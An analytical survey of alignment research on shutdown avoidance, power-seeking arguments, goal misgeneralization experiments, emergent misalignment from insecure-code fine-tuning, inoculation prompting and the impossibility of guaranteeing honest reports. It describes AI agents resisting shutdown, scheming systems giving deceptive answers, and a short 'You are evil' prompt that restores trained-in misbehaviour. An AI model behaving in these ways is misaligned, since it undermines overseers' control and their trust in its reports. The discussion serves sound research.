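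On Gallow's definition, Sia is biased towards an act if her chance of choosing it from *n* available acts is greater than 1/*n*. This threshold is low, since with ten acts an 11 per cent chance counts as a bias.

He proves that a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences has no bias toward either act. Suppose one act shuts Sia down, and the other keeps her running with nine equally likely results that she cannot control. The value of staying on is the average of nine random numbers, which is as likely to be below the value of shutdown as above it.

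If Sia can later *choose* among the nine results, the value of staying on is the highest of their nine values. If these values and the value of shutdown all come from the same distribution, there is a 9/10 chance that at least one of the nine is higher than the value of shutdown. Gallow's even odds therefore do not contradict the theorem about relabellings, which concerns agents that can choose where they end up.

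Gallow finds three biases:

- **Towards acts that leave less to chance.** He proves this for outcome values that follow the same normal distribution. Suppose one act has a certain result, while each of two others leads to one of four equally likely results. Averaging four values tends to produce something middling, so the certain act has about a 40 per cent chance of being the best and the others about 30 per cent each. The certain act is also the most likely to be the *worst*.
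- **Towards keeping her present desires.** Suppose Sia can choose between *a* and *b* with her present desires, or first adopt new desires that would make her choose *a*. Keeping her desires lets her pick the better of two outcomes, while changing them leads to only one. If the outcome values have the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.
- **Towards choices that allow more choices later.** Suppose Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different one tomorrow. If there are ten prizes in all, she waits with probability 9/10.

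None of these is a general bias towards survival. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a 1 in 6 chance of death. If she lives, she gets the same choice again. If her desires are chosen at random, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing may lead to further choices.

Gallow thinks these biases support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly. A person asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still unlikely to say either. An attempt to wipe out humanity might leave much to chance, because its outcome would depend on how people responded. A world without people might offer Sia fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on her. People might try to change her desires, but they might also help her satisfy them.

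These points are more convincing about catastrophe than about shutdown. If staying on gives Sia millions of outcomes to choose from, the third bias becomes close to certainty, so calling it weak would be misleading. But she can avoid shutdown without disempowering anyone, and whether avoiding it would lead her to disempower people depends on what they do and what she wants. Gallow also grants the random sampling only for the sake of argument, and considers it reasonable to object that training an agent for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task.

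### Dreamland

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also finds a gap between avoiding shutdown and disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would usually gather resources at the expense of other agents. Having more power in their technical sense only means that an agent is better placed to achieve its goals, which might include saving whales.

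Thorstad then uses the theorem to design an apparent solution to the shutdown problem. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland in one step, but it can only do harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere in the example. The theorem then implies that at least as many relabellings favour entering Dreamland as favour any alternative.

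If defenders of the theorem accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, engineers can remove the danger by adding a Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see hardly any difference between counting sheep and shutting down, they can no longer argue from the number of states, because shutdown would then be no less attractive for being a single state.

This is the partition problem again. In the Pac-Man game, death is one of three endings, so indifference over endings gives a probability of 1/3 that death is best. If we replace death with ten harmless dreams, the probability that one of the dreams is best is 10/12. Splitting "go right" into smaller goals changed the probabilities in the same way. The dreams add real states to the environment, whereas redescribing a goal adds none, but an agent may not care whether it dreams of four sheep or five.

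Defenders could answer that Dreamland is too small. An agent that stayed outside could also count sheep there and do many other things, so it would still have more options outside. This may save the prediction for real environments, but it does not show why sheep-counting states should be treated as distinct. That depends on which differences the agent's goal is sensitive to, and the theorem takes the list of states as given.

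### Relabelled values and actual values

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearranged versions of them. He describes an agent that assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of two states in one room and at most 1 to everything else. This agent will shut down, even though it might not if we swapped the 3 with one of its other values.

The theorem would be relevant if the agent could easily have had the rearranged values. Thorstad doubts that it could, and compares the agent to a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. The person values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Exchanging the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean a slightly different upbringing would have. Adding blackmail and murder gives 24 ways to assign four different values, 18 of which make some crime the best choice, but it hardly changes his chance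 of becoming a criminal.

The example is persuasive because we know a lot about how people acquire values. It refutes any argument that infers a probability directly from the number of relabellings, but it does not show that training gives agents good values. Thorstad thinks that a superintelligent agent with imperfect training could still reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. He reports that the language model GPT-4o rejected giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and gave sensible moral reasons. That is evidence that the model understands the moral objection, but weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do, because a scheming system would give the same answer.

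Turner and Tadepalli's version of the theorem avoids part of this objection because it can rearrange the settings of the training process instead of those of the finished agent. They speculate that different rewards in training would give an agent different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, most reward settings might produce agents that seek power, even though each agent acts only on its own values. But engineers do not choose reward settings at random, and Turner and Tadepalli do not claim to have proved that anyone will build a dangerous agent. They add that seeking power can be harmless if an agent's goals match ours, as when a mapping robot avoids deactivation because its owners want it to keep working.

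Turner and colleagues also anticipated the point about designers' intentions, suggesting that even designers who try to specify a good reward function may find it hard to avoid ones that encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem does not measure that difficulty. In the Pac-Man game, a designer who wants the agent to go left can write the 10 next to "death". In a trained network, nobody writes the agent's values down directly, so the difficulty depends on how training turns rewards into goals.

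## What trained systems do when two goals fit their training

Experiments can partly answer how training turns rewards into goals. Researchers can train the same kind of network many times on rewards that fit two goals, changing only the random seed, the number from which a program generates random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the training levels. They can then put each trained network in a situation where the two goals conflict. If training drew evenly from the two goals, about half the networks would pursue each. If inductive bias decides, nearly all of them should pursue the same one. Even ten networks that all pursue the same goal would be strong evidence against an even draw, which would produce that result only once in 512 attempts on average.

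Even if repeated runs consistently produce the same goal, the number of weight settings that lead to each goal could still explain the result. If 999 in every 1,000 well-scoring settings made an agent head right, a random draw from those settings would nearly always produce an agent that heads right. Repeated runs can show that training does not draw evenly from a particular list of goals. To find out whether it resembles an even draw from something more basic, such as weight settings, researchers also have to estimate how much of the space of weights each outcome occupies.

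### Coins, cheese and keys

One of the first experiments of this kind was the coin game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This happened with several random seeds. It is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained with rewards for the intended goal competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations.

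An agent that heads right also picks up many coins by accident, so its score alone does not reveal its goal. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment, and the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it. The paper promotes a method belonging to Armstrong's company, which looks better against a weak standard agent, but the result agrees with the original one.

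"Go right" could mean "keep moving right" or "reach the far wall", and Langosco and colleagues separated the two by letting the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The network also had a second output, called the critic, which estimated how much reward to expect and helped to train the part that chose the actions. But the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and hardly changed when the researchers added or removed the coin. One training run had produced two different proxies in the same network, so it may be too simple to speak of "the goal that the network learned".

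Agents pursued the coin much more reliably when it was randomly placed in just 2 per cent of the training levels, and a larger share of such levels helped further. If an agent that heads right gets 59 per cent of the displaced coins in passing, as Armstrong's did, it misses the coin in only about 0.8 per cent of all training levels. Even that small difference in reward was evidently enough to overcome the bias towards going right.

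The unintended goal was harder to train away in a maze game. The agent learned to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner, and in testing it went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then scattered the training cheese over a region around the corner. As they enlarged the region, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that an agent heading for the corner ends up near the cheese anyway and loses little time, whereas an agent that runs past a coin may lose the whole reward.

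In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of a level trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show the keys it already holds. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar maze to test a training method intended to prevent such failures. Most of the maze's levels with 3 keys and 10 chests barely distinguish the goal of collecting keys from the goal of opening chests.

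These results are evidence against the idea that a system is equally likely to learn any of the goals people would naturally list. Langosco and colleagues expect the proxy an agent learns to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it depends on simpler features or because the agent can make progress on it more often. This fits the results for keys and for moving right, but they did not test it by predicting which goal an agent would learn in new games.

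### How typical the games are

The games are weak evidence of how often systems learn a proxy instead of the intended goal, because the researchers built them to produce this failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this about many of their own examples in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They think inductive bias will usually make one goal much more likely than the others, but we cannot tell which one just from knowing that two goals fit the training.

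One of Shah and colleagues' examples came from an agent that another group had trained to learn from a partner. The agent earned reward by visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and in training its partner always visited them in that order. When Shah and colleagues paired it with a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed anyway and did far worse than an agent acting at random. Its past rewards were among its inputs, so it had the information it needed to stop following. Because nobody designed this agent to fail, it is better evidence that the problem can arise in ordinary work, though one case can't show how often it does.

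Training can also leave open a range of goals rather than just two. In one game, an agent collects apples, avoids monsters and can pick up shields against them. Shah and colleagues trained it on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always present, and then let it play for 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters and kept collecting shields, but less exclusively than an agent that always preferred shields to apples. Its training fit goals ranging from "prefer shields when monsters are present" to "always prefer shields", and the agent ended up somewhere in the middle. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered levels without monsters during training and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

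Ambiguity can also arise from the examples in a prompt, without any change to the weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples of a dialogue in which the model asks for the values of unknown letters and calculates a sum. Every example had exactly two unknowns. The model handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none it asked questions such as "What's 6?", even though the written instructions told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. "Ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question, then answer" both fit the ten examples, and the model's behaviour fitted the second.

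It is sometimes unclear whether the training was ambiguous. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The training may have contained few harmful questions, so that "always give an informative answer" fitted it as well as the intended goal did. But the people rating the answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, and may have preferred such advice. If so, the model learned what the ratings rewarded, and the two goals did not fit the training equally well.

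### When the seed decides

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, which suggests that networks attend to colour more than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the explanation was more complicated. They shrank the maze, which cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes, and trained more than 1,000 agents. The first 100 differed only in their random seeds, and most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents went for the line, while others still went for the gem.

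The agents' input represents each colour as amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is full red plus full green. A network can therefore find a yellow line from the red values alone or the green values alone. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that an agent relying on red misses the green line and heads for the gem, while one relying on green can go for the green line. To test this, they trained 100 new agents to reach a yellow line on a black background, then offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how often it chose the gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected more, so shape may also have influenced some agents.

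An observer who gave red and green a probability of 1/2 each would have done well here. The yellow line is equally bright in red and green, and if the starting weights for the two colours come from the same distribution, swapping the colours leaves the training problem almost unchanged. Jaynes looked for such symmetries, and this one is present in the training process as well as in the observer's information. The symmetry is fragile, however, and with textured backgrounds, whose colours are not spread evenly over the three channels, the agents responded quite differently to red and green lines. An observer who was instead indifferent between "colour" and "shape" would have given 1/2 to each and been wrong about the gem and the red line.

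A few runs can also miss rare outcomes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent competently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If an outcome has a 1 in 500 chance of occurring in each run, a hundred runs have an 82% chance of missing it. Comparing seeds thoroughly in a small maze takes little compute, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the same experiment infeasible for the largest models.

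### Language models with the same scores and different rules

The same pattern appears outside games. D'Amour and colleagues retrained models in several fields with new random seeds and found that models with similar scores on ordinary tests could still perform differently on other kinds of data.

In 2018, Thomas McCoy and two colleagues ran an experiment that comes particularly close to the test described above. They trained 100 networks of each of six designs on artificial data that fitted two rules equally well. With some designs, the networks consistently learned the same rule. With others, some networks strongly favoured one rule and some strongly favoured the other.

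In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 separate times. BERT had already learned from a large amount of text, and each run trained it further, on a smaller set of examples, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final part of the network changed between runs.

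All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on new examples of the same kind. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentences where a shallow rule gives the wrong answer. Under this rule, one sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other, so "the lawyer visited the doctor" would follow from "the doctor visited the lawyer". Guessing would get half of these cases right.

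| What makes the rule fail | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object change places | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| A phrase such as "by the manager" intervenes | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| A relative clause intervenes | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| A passive verb | 0% | 4% | 1% |

McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to many solutions that fit the training equally well, which makes the choice between them "essentially arbitrary". That explanation suits the first four rows better than the last. Every model failed almost completely on passive verbs, so the bias towards the shallow rule was close to absolute there. When a subject and object changed places, the seed made a great difference, but the models still leaned towards the shallow rule. They averaged 19 per cent, on a test where the shallow rule scores 0 per cent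 and correct grammar scores 100.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, which found that the more and less successful of these models lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of the weights where one can move between good solutions without passing through bad ones. The two groups therefore seem to be distinct kinds of solution, and small chance differences in training can determine which kind a model reaches.

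All of the models started from the same pretrained copy of BERT. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the models would have varied even more if each had started from a separately pretrained copy. An engineer who fine-tuned only one model could not have told from its ordinary test score whether it was near the top or bottom of the table's range.

### Whether training resembles a random draw of weights

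Training does not draw evenly from functions or from the goals people list, but it might draw evenly from the weights. In the toy network with two weights, an even draw gave "get the coin" a probability of about 0.40, which holds for training if it reaches each region about as often as random draws would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested that condition for small networks in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020).

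In their main experiment, a network learned from 10,000 pictures to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They then recorded its answers on 100 new pictures. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of answers, and each counted as a different function. Mingard and colleagues compared two probabilities for each function:

- **By training.** They trained the network from random starting weights up to a million times and counted how often each function appeared.
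- **By random weights.** They estimated how often each function would appear if they drew weights at random and kept only the networks that labelled every training picture correctly. Drawing real networks until one passed would take far too long, so they used a mathematical approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

The two sets of probabilities were very similar. Under both methods, the same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability. Trained networks got 1.88 per cent of the new pictures wrong on average, and random ones got 1.61 per cent wrong. Functions drawn with equal probability would have got about half of them wrong. The two methods also gave similar results for film reviews, pictures of clothing and several versions of the training method. An earlier paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards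 simple functions* (2018), had reported promising evidence of the same kind.

On this evidence, most of the inductive bias is present before training starts, because some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others. This makes counting weight settings a reasonable first approximation to training, which partly supports defenders of counting. But it doesn't support the claim that most of the weight settings that score well produce unintended goals.

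The agreement is also too rough to settle many questions about goals. For the most common functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. That is impressive when the probabilities of different functions vary by hundreds of orders of magnitude, but an observer choosing between two goals needs to tell even odds from ten to one. The experiment also tested nothing like a moved coin, because the new pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures.

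Later studies have refined the result but not overturned it. Some researchers had drawn random weights until a network fitted its training data, and found that the network did poorly on new data. Others had found that most weight settings that fit the training data also do well on new data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the two groups had used different amounts of data. They studied binary networks, in which each weight can take only two values, and estimated how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Ordinary training did better than random draws, but its advantage generally shrank as the training data grew.

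*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) presents a faster way to estimate the size of the region of weight space around a given network where behaviour stays the same. The estimates were smaller for networks deliberately trained to fail on new data, as expected if training favours large regions. The paper also proposes measuring the set of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. The share of starting weights that lead to "get the coin" would be almost exactly the probability that training produces that goal.

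### Narrow and broad lessons from the same data

A similar question arises about bad behaviour in large language models. Suppose engineers fine-tune a well-behaved model on examples in which it answers programming requests with code that has security flaws. The goal "write insecure code" fits these examples, but so do much broader goals, such as "act harmfully". Only the model's behaviour outside programming can distinguish the narrow goal from the broad one.

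In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of insecure code. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, the models wrote insecure code and also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming, so it depended on the model as well as the data. It did not appear when the training examples contained secure code or presented the insecure code as educational.

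The educational version makes it unlikely that training on flawed code is harmful in itself. When a user asks for an insecure program to teach a security class, supplying one is helpful, so "act harmfully" no longer explains the answers well, although "write insecure code" still does. The text around the code can therefore rule out a broad lesson while leaving the narrow one. In the main experiment, both lessons fit the training data, and the models did not keep to the narrow one.

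In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined whether training had reached the broad lesson by chance, in which case other runs might find a narrow one that fits equally well. They trained on one narrow set of data and varied the learning schedule to try to reach different solutions. They found no strong run that fitted the training data as well or better and also behaved better on broad questions. If training were equally likely to reach a narrow or a broad solution, they should have found narrow ones easily. However, they used only one set of data, and a narrow solution may exist that none of their schedules could reach.

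Zhang and colleagues could also predict much of the outcome before the narrow fine-tuning. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes a text, on the evaluation questions and used them to predict how well the fine-tuned model would behave on particular questions. As with the handwritten digits, a good part of the bias seems to be in place before the ambiguous training begins. An observer with access to the activations would therefore have evidence beyond the training data, and no reason to treat the narrow and the broad lesson as equally likely.

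A comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning suggests why the misbehaviour spreads. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for the training prompts and the unrelated evaluation prompts in directions with moderate to high overlap, so one change to the model may affect behaviour on both kinds of prompt. The misbehaviour was still uneven across questions, so "act harmfully" only roughly summarises what the models learned.

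If the surrounding words influence what a model learns from its training examples, engineers can choose those words to steer the learning. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training a model on examples that include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers trained models on insecure code with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. They then tested the models on general questions, with either no system prompt or one that described the model as helpful, honest and harmless. Emergent misalignment did not appear in either case.

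The model still learns the bad behaviour under this method, and a test prompt as short as "You are evil" easily brought it back. With the extra instruction, the training examples also fit another lesson, roughly "act harmfully when told to", and a model that learns this lesson looks well behaved by default. The result is further evidence against the idea that training picks from a fixed list of lessons with equal probability, since adding one sentence changed the models' default behaviour even though the code in the examples was insecure in both cases.

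It is also unclear what condition the models had learned. A prompt saying that the model writes insecure code brought back some of the broad misbehaviour, and so did one saying that it writes *secure* code. Neither prompt tells the model to be evil, but both mention code, as the training examples do. Engineers who tested these models only without a system prompt would have missed the harmful behaviour.

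## How to act when two goals stay tied

Moving the coin shows which goal a network has learned, but not which goal its designers wanted. If two candidates for the intended goal are tied, an agent or an engineer should first check whether more evidence could break the tie. People's behavior is the most plentiful evidence of what they want.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, such as that of a skilled player. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, a problem Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell already faced in 2000 in one of the first papers on the subject. A reward of zero for everything makes all actions equally good, so it fits whatever the player does.

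*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes two familiar sources of this ambiguity, following a classification by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. One is scale. Doubling every reward leaves the same behaviour optimal, so we cannot infer the size of the rewards from behaviour. The other is a shortage of situations. If someone plays only levels with the coin at the right-hand end, we cannot tell whether they want coins or distance. Watching an optimal player in enough different environments removes this second ambiguity.

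Real people do not play optimally, however, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that this creates an ambiguity that more observation may never remove. They explain behaviour using a reward and a planner that turns the reward into actions. The planner includes the person's skills, habits and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. A player who runs past a coin on a ledge may want to go right, or may want the coin but tend to overlook things on ledges. Even knowing exactly what the player would do in every level would not separate these explanations, because both predict the same actions.

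A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the reward and the planner, and find that some absurd explanations are very short. In one, the player has no preferences and just behaves this way. In another, the player gets a reward of 1 for each action they take. Each needs only a few more lines than a program that reproduces the behaviour.

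Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward in any explanation and have the planner reverse it back before planning, the behaviour stays the same and the program hardly gets longer. "She wants coins and is good at getting them" is therefore about as simple as "she hates coins and is exactly as good at getting what she hates".

The result about opposites is the more secure of the two because it needs only a programming language that can express a minus sign in a short piece of code. Armstrong and Mindermann label their other claim, that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, a conjecture. They support it with informal evidence, such as the detail needed to describe human biases and the way judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and they concede that someone could invent a language in which the right explanation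 is the shortest.

An agent that knows nothing about the planner can do badly however it acts. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best available choice would have. Whatever the agent does, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the largest regret possible. For example, suppose one of two actions is worth 1 and the other −1, so picking the wrong one has a regret of 2. An agent that doesn't know which is which can toss a coin to bring its expected regret down to 1, but it can't do better in the worst case.

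People nevertheless read each other's wishes fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and how they go wrong, which they did not get from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people usually succeed at easy tasks. This would rule out the player who hates coins but keeps collecting them, and a few demonstrations with the coin on a ledge could then break the tie. Bertrand's chord problem likewise needs an added assumption, about how the chord is chosen, before it has a single answer.

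### When a trained system reports what it knows

Designers could also question the trained system. In a new situation, it may have information that they cannot observe, including whether a plan would do what they want. But its answers help only if they are honest, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee honest answers.

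One example is a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels the training examples, all correctly. Later the system receives code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" both earned full reward in training, but they now lead to different answers.

Friedl and colleagues call this kind of tie goal-environment ambiguity. Let *U* be the training objective and *V* some other goal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The training environment is ambiguous between *U* and *V* if, under every set of conditions available for training,

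the policies with the highest expected *U* = the policies with the highest expected *V*.

The ambiguity matters when the goals also diverge substantially, meaning that in some other circumstances every policy that is best for *V* does very badly on *U*. Together, the two conditions give a strict definition of an underdetermined objective. An agent that headed right and missed one coin in ten thousand levels would not meet it, because its policy would be slightly worse than the best.

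An agent that pursues *V* perfectly everywhere is also perfect for *U* under the training conditions. A method that may produce any agent that is perfect for *U* under those conditions may therefore produce this one, which does very badly by *U* under some other conditions.

To apply this to honesty, let *U* reward the true answer and *V* the answer the evaluator would give. If the evaluator never errs in training but would err elsewhere, training may produce an "evaluation simulator", a system that outputs what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator already makes predictable mistakes in training, the outcome is worse, because every agent that gets the best possible feedback will repeat those mistakes, even where it has the information to answer correctly.

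The theorem assumes that training is indifferent between capable agents. Friedl and colleagues mean that, for all the developers know, training may produce any of them. This assumption assigns no probabilities, so it is much weaker than the principle of indifference, which would give the agents equal credence. A method that produced an honest agent in 999 runs out of 1,000 would still satisfy it. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not show how often training succeeds, so the word "impossibility" in the paper's title overstates the result.

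Developers can get round the theorem by using a training method that is not indifferent. The experiments on trained networks suggest that many methods strongly favour one goal, and a method known to favour honesty would be enough. But the developers have to know which goal the method favours, and in the coin game it favoured the wrong one. Friedl and colleagues give an example of a method that is not indifferent, which keeps training until the agent passes a capability threshold. That excludes weak agents, but an evaluation simulator could pass the threshold as easily as an honest agent.

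Another way is to look inside the network. The theorem covers feedback that depends only on behaviour, and two systems that behave alike may still differ internally. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity represents, but they do not offer a working method.

Developers can also break a tie by extending what they can check. In some training examples, they could plant bugs that an ordinary reviewer would miss, and reward the system for reporting them. This would separate the truth from the ordinary reviewer's opinion, but still not from the opinion of someone who knows about the planted bugs, which matters wherever that person would be wrong too.

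### One choice under different rules

Suppose the tie remains and the agent has to act. Serving goal A is worth 10 if A is the right goal and 0 if B is, and these values are reversed for serving B. A compromise is worth 6 either way.

| Action | Payoff if A is right | Payoff if B is right | Average with equal credence | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Serve B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
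| Compromise | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

If the agent gives each goal a credence of 1/2, the compromise has the highest expected payoff. Suppose someone then points out that B covers two variants, as "go right" covers "keep moving right" and "reach the far wall", and that serving B pays 10 if either variant is the right goal. If the agent divides its credence equally among the three possibilities, A gets 1/3 and B gets 2/3. Serving B now has an expected payoff of 6.67, more than the compromise's 6, although the agent has learned nothing about what its designers want.

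The compromise is best whenever the credence in B is between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent that can justify a credence somewhere in that range doesn't need the principle of indifference to set it at exactly 1/2. An imprecise credence that stays within the range leads to the same choice. The choice of partition matters only because it can move the agent's credence out of the range.

Minimax regret, which needs no credences, picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. Serving the wrong goal has a regret of 10, while the compromise has a regret of 4 whichever goal is right. Splitting B into variants misled the agent with equal credences, but it does not change the choice under minimax regret, because the compromise still has a regret of 4 under each variant.

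The agent may also be able to ask which goal is right, which lowers its payoff by *k*. If the answer is always correct, the agent ends up with 10 − *k*. With equal credence in A and B, asking beats the compromise if *k* is below 4. After the split, asking beats the 6.67 from serving B only if *k* is below 3.33. Under minimax regret, asking has a regret of *k* in every case, and the limit is 4 both before and after the split. If the answer is right only nine times in ten, following it yields 9 − *k* on average, and the limits for an agent that maximises expected payoff fall to 3 and 2.33.

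All of these comparisons depend on 10 points of A being worth as much as 10 points of B. We cannot learn this from behaviour, because doubling a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann call that ambiguity unproblematic, which is right for an agent with a single goal, because its order of preference stays the same. It becomes a problem when an agent weighs two goals. If we double the payoffs under B, serving B has an average payoff of 10 and the compromise only 9, so the agent with equal credences switches to B. An agent using minimax regret still chooses the compromise, whose largest regret is now 8, against 10 for serving B. But if we triple the original payoffs under B, the compromise has a largest regret of 12, so that agent serves B as well.

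Regret also depends on which other actions are available. Suppose the original table also had a gamble that pays 18 if A is right and loses 8 if B is. The rule would not recommend the gamble, because its largest regret is 18. But the gamble raises the best possible payoff under A from 10 to 18, which raises the compromise's largest regret to 12. Serving A still has a largest regret of 10, so the rule now recommends serving A, even though the only change is an option the agent will not take. Maximizing expected payoff with equal credences avoids this problem. The gamble is worth 5 on average, and the compromise remains best.

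Minimax regret also ignores how likely each goal is. An agent that is 99 per cent sure of A would still compromise and get 6, although serving A would get it 9.9 on average. Splitting one possibility into several does not change the recommended choice, but adding a new one can, however far-fetched it is. If someone adds a third possible goal under which the compromise loses 5 and serving either A or B gains 10, the compromise has a largest regret of 15 and is no longer recommended.

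### Training against the largest regret

Designers can apply minimax regret earlier, during training. Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy have little influence if they are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies an alternative in which a second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward and trains the agent on those.

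The paper proves one theorem about each approach. In the theorem about the first, the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and *α* is the share of training levels that separate the two goals. Because training rarely finds the best policy, the theorem assumes it may stop at any policy whose average reward is within *ε* of the highest. If *α* is no greater than *ε*, one of these policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly in every level. It loses at most 1 point in each separating level, and so at most *α* on average, but its losses can be large if separating levels become common after training. The theorem establishes only that training can produce such a policy, since it leaves out inductive bias.

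Under the second theorem, a policy whose maximum regret is within *ε* of the smallest achievable has an expected reward for the intended goal within *ε* of the best possible, on any mixture of the available levels. The proof requires that the agent can see which level it is in. Some policy then does as well as possible in every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within *ε* of that has a regret of at most *ε* in any level, and therefore in any mixture of levels. If the agent cannot see everything about its level, some regret may be unavoidable and the guarantee becomes weaker.

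Regret matters here because training on the levels with the lowest scores would not work. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy scores zero, so an adversary trained to find low scores could keep choosing such levels, and the agent would learn nothing from them. Regret on these levels is also zero, so an adversary trained to find high regret gains nothing by choosing them.

The experiments used mazes with the cheese usually in the top left corner, mazes with the cheese usually on a dish, and the maze game with keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of separating levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents on separating levels alone. In the corner maze and the game with keys, agents trained in the ordinary way pursued the proxy unless separating levels made up about 10 per cent of training. In the maze with the dish, 1 per cent was enough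 to prevent this.

All the regret-based methods produced agents that found the cheese in the corner maze when 1 per cent of the levels separated the goals, and some worked with a much smaller share of such levels. The most advanced adversary stored high-regret levels and made small random changes to them. When the researchers also gave it the true best score for each level, the method remained robust in all three games at every share they tested above zero.

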